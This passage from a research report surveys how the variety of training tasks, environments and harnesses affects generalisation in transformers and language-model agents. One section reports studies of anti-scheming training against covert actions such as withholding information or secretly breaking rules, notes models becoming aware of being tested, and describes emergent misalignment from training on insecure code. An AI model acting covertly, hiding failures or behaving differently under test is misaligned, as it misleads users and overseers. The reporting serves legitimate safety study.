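ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²).

Here ŵ is the estimate of w, Sᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This memorising estimator gives most weight to the training tasks that fit the prompt best and can never produce an answer outside the range of the training tasks.

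For new tasks from the same normal distribution, the best estimator is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, one example per row, y holds the results and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula at all.

Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² is 0.25. The new task is w = 3, and the prompt holds one noiseless example with x = 1 and y = 3. The squared error is 4 for the first training task and 16 for the second, so their weights are in the ratio e⁻⁸ : e⁻³². Nearly all the weight goes to the first task, so the memorising estimator gives about 1. Ridge regression gives 3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4.

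| Prompt | Memorising estimator | Ridge regression | True w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example of a training task | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| One example of a new task | 1.00 | 2.40 | 3 |
| Ten examples of a new task | 1.00 | 2.93 | 3 |

More examples make ridge regression more accurate but make no difference to the memorising estimator. But the memorising estimator does better than ridge regression on the training task, so training favours memorising.

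### The task diversity threshold

In the main experiment, w had 8 numbers and each prompt had up to 16 examples. Raventós and colleagues increased M in powers of two, up to about a million, and trained each model on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 tasks, the models' errors closely matched those of the memorising estimator. As the number of tasks grew further, the models did much better than that estimator on new tasks and gradually approached ridge regression.

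They then gave the models more training prompts from the same tasks. When M, the number of training tasks, was below a certain value, the extra data made the model's predictions more like the memorising estimator's. Above that value, it made them more like ridge regression's and improved performance on new tasks. This value is the task diversity threshold, above which a model learns a general method instead of relying on the tasks it was trained on. It lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768).

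A decent score on new tasks doesn't show that a model is above the threshold. With 1,024 training tasks, the model beat the memorising estimator on new tasks, but training on more data from the same tasks moved it away from ridge regression.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 numbers to 2¹⁶ for 32. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of w, so a model that relied on a training task close to every new one would have needed far more tasks.

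The network and the training method also affected the threshold. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making that model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger model had no effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse, so a low threshold isn't worth pursuing for its own sake.

### The number of tasks and their spread

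Raventós and colleagues drew their tasks from the whole range of possibilities, however many they used. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, limited the range as well as the number. Each of their tasks was a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, measured by the angle from the pole to the cap's edge, so 90 degrees is a hemisphere and 180 degrees is the whole sphere.

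When the cap was smaller than about 120 degrees, the model did well on new tasks inside it and worse on those outside. With larger caps it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. This threshold rose to about 135 degrees when the results were noisy or the model had to classify the inputs. It did not change with the depth of the network or the number of dimensions.

A cap of 120 degrees covers three quarters of the sphere in three dimensions, and about 94% in the ten dimensions of the main experiment. Models trained on caps of 45 degrees or more generalised to some extent to tasks outside their cap, but they did equally well everywhere only after training on most of the sphere.

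Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the size of the cap they came from. Models trained on too few tasks failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks could handle new ones inside the cap, but only those trained on a large cap could also handle tasks outside it. Similarly, a robot trained in two thousand kitchens on one housing estate may be able to work in all the estate's other kitchens but in few elsewhere.

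That may be enough for some companies. When given only a few examples, the models trained on small caps did better inside their caps than least squares, a general method similar to ridge regression. A company that serves only one estate might prefer a specialised robot.

Even the wide caps varied only w. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers mostly failed when the distribution of inputs changed, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks.

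### Why a general method appears at all

Memorising gives a lower training error, so it is odd that a model ever learns anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between error and complexity. In their account, the model's behaviour is a mixture of the two solutions, and the log of the odds in favour of memorising is

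γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's error is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex that solution is, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run it. The constants γ and α, and a third constant inside ΔK, come from fitting the formula to trained models. Early in training the first term is small, so the formula favours the simpler general method. As N grows, the memorising solution's lower error can outweigh its complexity, and the model shifts towards memorising. With more training tasks, the memorising solution is more complex and its advantage in error is smaller, so the shift comes later. The formula closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three problems. It also fitted the finding that wider networks memorised more, if complexity was given less weight for them.

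*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) describes the general method as an unfinished version of the memorising one. In the example with tasks 1 and −1, when the prompt contains one example at x = 1, the memorising estimator's answer is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. The straight line through zero that best fits this curve on the training data is 0.8y. For y = 3 it gives 2.4, the same answer as ridge regression. A model that has learned only this line therefore solves new tasks, and it starts to fail on them as further training bends the line towards the S-shaped curve.

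The line matches ridge regression because the tasks 1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as the normal distribution of all tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that such statistics of the training set matter more than the number of tasks. They tested this on a network with fixed random features, using four tasks of three numbers each. The tasks averaged zero and had equal spread in every direction, so they formed the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion prompts.

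Transformers gave a similar result with 256 tasks. With an ordinary random set, the model eventually memorised the tasks. When Turnbull and Simon adjusted the set so that its fourth-order statistics also matched a normal distribution, the model kept the general method throughout training. Nobody can arrange kitchens this precisely, because nobody knows which few numbers describe a kitchen. Still, the result supports choosing environments that differ evenly in every respect that matters, as the theory of shared representations also recommends.

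Most of their theory concerns learners with fixed features, which may sacrifice more accuracy on training tasks to gain generality than ordinary networks do. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that more varied training tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones for both kinds of learner. The learner with fixed features lost accuracy on its training tasks, while the ordinary network mainly improved on new ones.

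### A race between two circuits

The change can also depend on which solution the network learns first. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, which are tables of the probability of each next symbol given the current one. A general method counts which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. A memorising method works out which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalls its table.

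The network memorised the chains when it was trained on fewer than about 94 of them, and learned to count when it was trained on more. The parts of the network that count took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising took longer with more chains. Whichever method began to predict well first received most of the further training. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. Slowing down the learning of the counting method about doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorising easier, raised the threshold tenfold.

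The change was sharp. With 94 chains, the robot learned to count early in some of the 64 runs with different random seeds, had still not learned after 50,000 steps in others, and few runs fell in between. A developer whose training set is near the threshold could get either type of robot by chance, so a pilot study should include several runs with different seeds.

### Whether long training undoes the change

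A model that has learned a general method can lose it. When trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network learned to count and later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues expect counting to last with more than 7,000 chains, because the network would no longer have room to store all the tables. They extrapolated this threshold from how long the counting phase lasted as the number of chains grew. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, was about 5,000.

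In the regression problem, Raventós and colleagues found no such reversal above the threshold. When they trained their small model four times as long, it kept moving towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this would continue forever, and no experiment has settled the question. In their runs, models that still generalised after 100,000 steps were approaching both estimators, but the memorising one faster. They think a reversal is likely with enough training, although under their formula it may never happen if there are so many tasks that the two estimators nearly agree.

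More tasks at least delay the reversal. In the small model of Raventós and colleagues, each doubling of the number of tasks, up to about 1,000, delayed the point at which the model agreed most closely with ridge regression by about 38%. Wurgaft and colleagues measured a later point, when the model became closer to the memorising estimator than to the general one, and found that the training time needed to reach it grew more than in proportion to the number of tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which compares 10 training tasks with 100, reports that the number of tasks can completely change how the test error develops during training, while the training error falls steadily in both cases.

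A developer can protect against a reversal without knowing which theory is right, by saving copies of the model during training, testing each on unseen tasks and keeping the best. The developer can't detect a reversal from the training score, because it keeps improving while the model memorises.

### New tasks made from familiar steps

Many tasks share steps with other tasks. If a task has T steps and each step is one of D operations, there are D^T possible tasks, so ten operations and five steps give 100,000. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that training on about D of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, can be enough to generalise to all D^T. This is possible because a model can learn the operations separately and reuse them in any order.

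Carrying out the steps one at a time helps a model generalise. In the same work, transformers struggled to learn parity problems, which ask whether a count is odd or even, from examples in the prompt when they had to answer at once. They generalised well when they wrote out the intermediate steps. A deliberately bad choice of training tasks hindered generalisation. For instance, if one operation never comes last in the training tasks, the model gets no practice at finishing with it.

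Knowing each step is not always enough to carry out a sequence, because one step can change the conditions for the next. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) gives this as the reason applying one function to the output of another is harder for transformers than adding or multiplying the two functions. A robot that has practised rinsing plates and, separately, stacking dry ones may drop a wet plate when it has to rinse and then stack.

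Tests of this ability can be too easy. A model that has memorised the result of "add 2, then add 3" can use it for "add 3, then add 2", because both add 5. According to *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), many reported successes of models that answer without intermediate steps may be artefacts of benchmark design. Before holding out a sequence of steps for testing, a developer should check that no training sequence has the same effect.

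### A test for other systems

The same comparison works without exact formulas, as long as the developer can predict roughly what each kind of system would do:

1. Describe what a system that relied on its training tasks would do in a new situation. A simple guess is that it finds the most similar training case and repeats what worked there.
2. Describe what a system with a general method would do.
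3. Find or build situations where the two would behave differently. Situations where they agree reveal nothing about which one the system is.
4. Record what the system does and how close it comes to each prediction.

For the table-clearing robot, the developer could copy a training kitchen as closely as possible but move the sink to the opposite wall. A robot that relies on its memory of the training kitchen will carry the plates to where the sink used to be. The renamed actions in WebShop are a similar test, because an agent that is repeating its training runs will keep using the old names.

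Wurgaft and colleagues give a formula for the last step. If d is a measure of how much two sets of answers differ, then

relative distance = ½ · [1 + (d(system, general) − d(system, memorising)) / d(general, memorising)].

The score is 0 for a system that matches the general method and 1 for one that matches the memorising method. In the example with w = 3, where the general method gives 2.4 and the memorising method gives 1, a model that answered 2.05 would score 0.25. The developer should also report the two distances separately, because a system equally far from both predictions scores 0.5 even if it uses neither method.

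A single test can also miss a gradual change. Raventós and colleagues tested models on tasks at many points between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the model followed the memorising estimator at every point, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint. A developer could move the sink a little further in each test and record where the robot starts to go wrong.

A developer who can afford another training run can also train for longer on the same environments. If performance in unseen environments then gets worse, this suggests that the system is below its threshold and needs more varied environments. Mediratta and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained WebShop agents for longer, though ordinary overfitting to the wording of the instructions could also explain it.

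### What does not carry over to large models

The thresholds range from 94 to over 16,000 even among these small problems, and they depend on the size of the network, the length of training and the choice of tasks. One learner needed only four well-placed tasks. None of the thresholds is therefore a target for a language model or a household robot.

It is also unclear what would count as one task in a large language model's training text, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. Without a list of tasks, researchers cannot compare M with a threshold or construct an exact memorising estimator. A large model may also mix many partial strategies, whereas only two strategies matter in the regression problem.

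A larger model could be more or less likely to memorise its training tasks. Gibson and colleagues found that a network with more room to represent tasks could memorise many more of them, which suggests that large models need more variety before memorising stops being effective. But a large model may see most of its data too few times to memorise it. A later stage of training may then repeat a small set of specialised tasks many times. A developer who adds such a stage should repeat the tests afterwards, because the model may lose a general method it had before.

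## Training language-model agents for environments they have not seen

The best evidence on how many environments a language-model agent needs comes from training agents in some environments and testing them in others. Reinforcement learning in one environment has raised agents' scores there by as much as 79 points, but has raised their scores in other environments by only about three points on average.

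An agent that handles bookings for a travel firm can face changes in its instructions, tasks, environment and harness. Customers can word the same request in many ways, and the task may be to change a date, issue a refund or add a bag. Another firm's booking system is a new environment, with different tools and perhaps a rule against changes on the day of departure. The harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. It determines what the tools are called and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

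Developers began by varying the instructions and tasks. Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks, each described in words, so that it can follow descriptions of new ones. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model on between one and seven kinds of task, such as translation and summarisation, and tested it on three other kinds. The average score on the three unseen kinds rose with almost every kind they added to the training. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected more than 1,600 tasks. Scores on unseen tasks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. Using more than 64 examples per task made little difference.

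In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) finetuned models on up to 1,836 tasks, but most of the improvement came from the first 282. They suggested that the later tasks may have added little variety, or that the training mainly taught the model to express what it already knew. Most of these tasks needed only a single written answer, whereas an agent has to act repeatedly and respond to the results.

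### What an agent learns from one environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. The agents shopped online in WebShop, answered questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafted items in TextCraft, did household chores in ALFWorld and moved around a grid in BabyAI. The table shows the results for the larger of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B.

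| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model generalised much better to new tasks in the same environment. After it was trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

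The effect of training on other environments varied widely, which the averages do not show. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because both environments require searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list.

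Training in a second environment can lower an agent's score elsewhere if it teaches a bad habit. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Agents trained in all five environments, together or in sequence, did well in all five. That result is useful to a company that knows where its agent will work, but the training left no unseen environment to test the agents in.

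One environment can be enough if only its contents will change. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to search for information in a fictional world, then tested them in a newly generated world and in another ten times the size, neither of which shared any facts with the training data. The agents' accuracy followed the same pattern as in the training world, and the Qwen2.5 models still made more searches when a question needed more steps. Similarly, a booking agent that will always use the same software needs practice with many kinds of booking, but may not need to train on other firms' systems.

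### Which environments help elsewhere

Some training environments do less damage to an agent's other abilities. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). Because the original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, they prepared two starting versions. One had a little reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other was then trained to imitate recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld.

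Two properties of the training environment correlated with better performance in other environments. The first was the amount of information the agent had to read at each step, measured in characters. The second was planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps per attempt, with each failed attempt counted as 50 steps, the maximum.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Rank for performance elsewhere |
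|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Agents did not always do better in a new environment when it resembled the one they had trained in. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in a building, yet an agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 10.0% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 13.0% for one trained in Sokoban. Both fell below the starting model's 18.0%. Four environments are too few to establish a general rule, and Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as indicative.

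They tested the effect of information more directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts, without changing the task or the correct actions. For example, a room in ALFWorld might contain a monitor showing a shopping page. Across 15 combinations of starting model, training environment and test environment, the published success rates rose in 11, stayed the same in one and fell in three. For one WebShop-trained agent, success rose from 10.8% to 17.8% in ALFWorld but fell from 12.8% to 11.0% in Sokoban.

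This light randomisation mostly limited the harm from training. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the agent still did worse in the unseen environment than before reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues found a small average gain with different models, but because the results vary, a developer can't assume that narrow training is harmless. Adding a little text had no noticeable effect, and adding too much made the training tasks hard to learn.

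Step-by-step reasoning also helped agents in unfamiliar environments. When the experimenters switched it off in both training and testing, one ALFWorld-trained agent improved from 73% to 77% in ALFWorld but fell from 15.2% to 0.8% in WebShop. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld would have chosen the version without reasoning and missed the drop in WebShop. Most of the exceptions were in Sokoban, where one agent trained in WebShop solved 17.8% of the puzzles without reasoning and 12.8% with it.

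### More tasks or more environments

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need to train under many sets of rules if they must cope with new ones, and that adding tasks under the same rules does not replace this variety. They count two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them. Two booking systems with different code but identical tools, responses and feedback would count as one environment.

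They argue for their position without running experiments of their own. They also accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules, which fits the results from fictional worlds. They discuss another objection, that a few carefully built environments with reliable scoring may be more useful than many generated ones.

The largest of these experiments on the number of environments suggests that training on more of them helps, at least up to a point. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments for *Agent-World*, a project of Renmin University and ByteDance. For each environment, one AI agent collected data from the web, and another wrote tools for using the data and tests to check the tools. The researchers then trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments. The average score in four areas of existing tool-use benchmarks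 rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments.

About half of that increase came from web search alone, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Larger sets of environments may also have contained more tasks, which would explain part of the improvement. But on one group of function-calling tests, the fully trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.3%, lower than the 90.2% scored by the model it started from.

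A much smaller collection can also work. *EnvFactory* (2026) compares training on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose with each increase for all three models. The second increase brought a smaller gain, which was likely anyway because it added only 10 environments instead of 25, though the paper treats the smaller gain as a sign of diminishing returns. With 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, the best version outperformed systems trained on far more of both.

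DeepSeek reported a larger programme in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), with more than 1,800 generated environments and 85,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on the generated tasks improved performance on separate tool-use benchmarks. A version trained with reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments did not improve on those benchmarks. This is some of the better evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim, because that version had plenty of practice, but on fewer kinds of task.

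*RLVE* (2025) comes closer to separating variety from quantity. Its environments are programs that can each generate unlimited problems and check the answers. Training on more of these environments, with the same setup otherwise, improved all four models' performance on 50 held-out environments. Since even one environment could supply unlimited data, the improvement probably came from variety. But these environments train reasoning, so a new one is more like a new kind of problem than a new booking system. The result so far supports adding kinds of task at least as much as it supports changing the rules.

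*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a coding model. Training on 20,000 generated problems, spread over four kinds of exercise, transferred better to mathematics than training on 25,000 real contest problems. The generated problems may have differed from the real ones in other ways, so variety is not the only possible explanation.

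Comparing more rules with more tasks for the same amount of training would settle the question, but none of these experiments does so. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, also point out that researchers have not yet established scaling laws for environments and have done little work on measuring their diversity. A developer can run the comparison on a small scale, for example by training one agent on 1,000 tasks in 10 booking systems and another on 1,000 tasks in 100, then testing both in systems that neither has used.

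### Training through more than one harness

An agent can fail in a familiar environment because the harness has changed. Renaming the actions in WebShop, for example, ruined one agent's performance. A new harness may also change the instructions, the observation format and the order in which the agent has to work.

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the observations, the management of earlier context and the workflow. They made three versions of each part. One version of the tool interface, for instance, had tools with meaningless names and decoy tools that did nothing. Choosing one version of each part gives 3⁵, or 243, possible harnesses.

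They chose 18 harnesses for training so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. Two parts with three versions each have nine possible pairs, so the number of harnesses had to be a multiple of nine. A standard result on such designs also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses, so 18 was the smallest possible number.

The researchers then trained models on office-style tasks, such as working with files, through either one harness or all 18, with the same training budget. They tested the models through 18 other combinations and through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose harness was not among the 243. The table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores on one set of unseen tasks.

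| Training | The single training harness | 18 held-out harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training through one harness left a gap of nearly 12 points between that harness and the held-out ones. Training through 18 harnesses reduced the gap to one point and barely lowered performance in the original harness. The advantage was smaller in Claude Code, probably because it was new as a whole, whereas the held-out harnesses were new combinations of familiar parts.

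The first few harnesses made the most difference. For the smaller Qwen3-4B on the same tasks, the held-out score was 37.3 after training through one harness, 48.8 through three well-chosen ones and 52.8 through 18 well-chosen ones. Training through all 243 with the same budget did worse than the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. With 18 harnesses picked at random, the score was only 47.9, slightly below the score for the chosen three. On another benchmark the random 18 did better than the three, so the number of harnesses still matters, but a developer who chooses them badly can lose much of the benefit of adding more.

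### Imitation or trial and error

The training method may also affect how much variety an agent needs. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. In one experiment, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

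The failure may have come as much from the training examples as from the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of it to training prompts that always had the same wording. When the prompts varied, supervised models could handle changed instructions in the card game and in Sokoban. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems. Supervised training with both changes matched or beat reinforcement learning.

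The harness study also suggests that variety can matter more than the training method. Bai and colleagues trained models through a single harness, OpenClaw, and tested them in Claude Code. Averaged over three benchmarks, the larger model scored 38.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 36.3 after reinforcement learning. It scored 41.2 after reinforcement learning through the 18 varied harnesses. The three training setups ranked in the same order for the smaller model.

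Supervised training before reinforcement learning can also help an agent retain its skill in the environments it covers, while making it lose more skill in others. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning in Sokoban cut one model's success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%. A version first trained to imitate recorded runs, including some from WebShop, fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. None of the recordings came from Sokoban, and when reinforcement learning was done in WebShop, this version's success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The version that had not trained on recordings stayed at about 12.5%.

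A company that trains its agent on recordings of staff using three booking systems may therefore make it more reliable in those three and less reliable in a fourth. Reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily solve this, as the agents trained in BabyAI showed. The easiest precaution is to vary the wording of the instructions and the names of the tools, whichever method the company uses.

### Carrying good conduct into new settings

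Developers also train agents in conduct, such as being truthful with users and taking only authorised actions. A booking agent may learn to be honest in ordinary conversation but still hide a failed refund when using tools.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that training against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information or secretly breaking rules, can carry over to new situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles against such actions. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. These results compare each model before and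 after training, so they don't show how much the variety of the training data contributed.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of distinct training examples affects the spread of bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It gave fewer such answers when they trained it on only 500 of the examples, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same, so more varied examples had spread the conduct further.

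Good conduct may generalise in the same way, but this experiment can't establish that. A developer could test it by training one model on many examples of honesty in conversation and another on the same number of examples spread across conversation, coding, email and bookings. The developer should then test both models on a kind of work missing from both training sets, where the agent has something to gain by hiding a mistake.

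### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games for testing agents in unfamiliar environments. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.50% around the benchmark's release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

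OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model received both scores on the same day in September, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

Both scores come from the same model, so further training does not explain the 37-point difference. Context management affects which of its earlier moves the model can still see. This probably matters a great deal in games where the model has to remember what each action did, although the two scores alone are not enough to tell which feature helped. A company that wants to know how well Astra will handle its booking system should therefore test it with the harness it plans to use.

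The higher score doesn't mean that the harness supplied the solutions or that Astra would do nearly as well in any unfamiliar software. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% can't be credited to more varied training either, because the models differ in many other ways. Developers have also had time to practise on the published example games and build similar ones, so a held-out game may now be a new example of a familiar kind of environment. A booking system with unfamiliar tools and rules would still be a new kind.

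## Choosing which environments to add when the number is limited

A developer who can add only a few more environments should choose them deliberately, because random additions often repeat what the agent has already learned. A few well-chosen additions can do as well as many random ones, as Bai and colleagues found with harnesses. The best way to choose depends mainly on where the environments come from. A simulator can produce thousands, whereas someone has to rearrange a real kitchen by hand to make each new one.

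### Random variation in simulation

The simplest method is domain randomisation, which sets each adjustable feature of a simulated world at random within a chosen range. Tobin and colleagues popularised it in 2017. They trained a network to locate objects by giving it simulated images with random colours, lighting and camera positions, then used it to guide a real robot arm. If the simulated images vary enough, the network may process real images as one more variation.

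In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice of how widely to vary a simulator's settings when it trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training began with fixed settings. The program regularly tested the policy with one feature, such as the size of the cube, at the edge of its current range. If the policy did well, the program widened the range, and if it did badly, narrowed it. The variation therefore grew as the policy improved, and nobody had to guess in advance how much the policy could handle.

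Randomly chosen settings rarely produce some of the most useful environments. Walls placed at random, for example, seldom form a maze with a long route through it. Random environments may also be trivial, impossible or irrelevant to the intended task (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*).

In one study, a system was trained on small grid worlds and tested on Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games. Training on five handmade levels gave better results than training on 64 random ones. People had designed the five to include chance events and to make it hard to tell which action had earned a reward. Adding random levels also improved results, but much more slowly. The system was learning a method for training other agents, which then practised in the test games, so this result may not hold for an agent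 that has to act in a new level without practice.

### Levels that are solvable but not yet solved

A program can also search for levels that the agent finds difficult. If it looks only for the lowest scores, it will choose levels that nobody could solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled off. PAIRED, a method from 2020, avoids this by training a second agent alongside the first and rewarding the level generator for the gap between their scores. The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. The gap estimates regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used regret to correct wrong goals in their mazes.

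Prioritised level replay, from 2021, generates levels at random and returns most often to those where the agent seems to have the most left to learn. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, give a common scoring rule for an attempt of H steps:

score = (1/H) · Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ,ₜ₊₁,… (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ).

Here δₖ measures how much better step k turned out than the agent had predicted. It is the reward at that step plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the previous estimate. The constants γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, reduce the weight of later steps.

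Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, succeeds with probability p, and predicts a return of p throughout each attempt. With γ and λ set to 1, a success scores 1 − p and a failure scores 0, so the average score is p(1 − p). A maze the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always solves scores 0. A maze it never solves also scores 0, whether it is impossible or just too hard for the agent at present.

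One loop of the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a store of random levels, each with a score.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, generate a new random level and let the agent attempt it without learning from it. On tails, pick a level from the store, favouring high scores, and train the agent on it.
3. Calculate the level's score from the attempt.
4. If the level is new and has a higher priority than one in the store, add it and remove the level with the lowest priority.
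5. Go back to step 2.

The algorithm also gives some priority to levels that the agent has not attempted recently, since their scores may be out of date.

### Near-copies and how to avoid them

Two mazes that differ only by a wall far from the route can both score 0.25, even though an agent that had practised on one could probably solve the other. The store can therefore fill up with near-copies. Li and colleagues correct this with a distance term. They record which states the agent passes through in each level and what it does there, then use the Wasserstein distance to measure how much one level's records would have to change to match another's. A level's distance from the store is its distance from the most similar level in it.

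The probability of replaying a level then combines the two measures:

P = ρ · P_distance + (1 − ρ) · P_score.

The formula favours levels that rank highly on distance and on learning potential, and ρ sets the balance between the two. Because the distance depends on the agent's behaviour, a wall that never affects the agent adds nothing to it. In tests, choosing levels by distance alone worked better than by learning potential alone, and combining the two worked best.

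A score that works for one kind of learner may fail for another. When Jackson and colleagues used the scoring rule above to choose levels for their system, the rule did worse than random choice on three of the four Min-Atar games. A different score, based on how far the system fell short of a standard algorithm on the same level, did best on all four. They also ranked 10,000 levels by this score. Training on the highest-ranked levels beat training on the same number of random ones, but the advantage shrank as the sets grew, so careful selection matters most when there are few levels.

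### Changing one factor at a time

In the real world, the developer usually has to arrange each setting by hand. Suppose a robot must cope with five factors, such as table height and type of plate, and each has ten values. There are 100,000 combinations. If the developer starts from one ordinary setting and changes a single factor each time, it needs only 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 settings to include every value of every factor.

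In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with a robot that puts a fork in a container. They varied five factors with four values each and recorded ten demonstrations in each of 16 settings, instead of covering all 1,024 combinations. They then tested the robot on new pairs of values. It succeeded in 59 of 90 cases when it had also trained on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot recordings, and in 28 when it had not. When it had trained on BridgeData V2 but the new demonstrations came from only one setting, it succeeded in 22.

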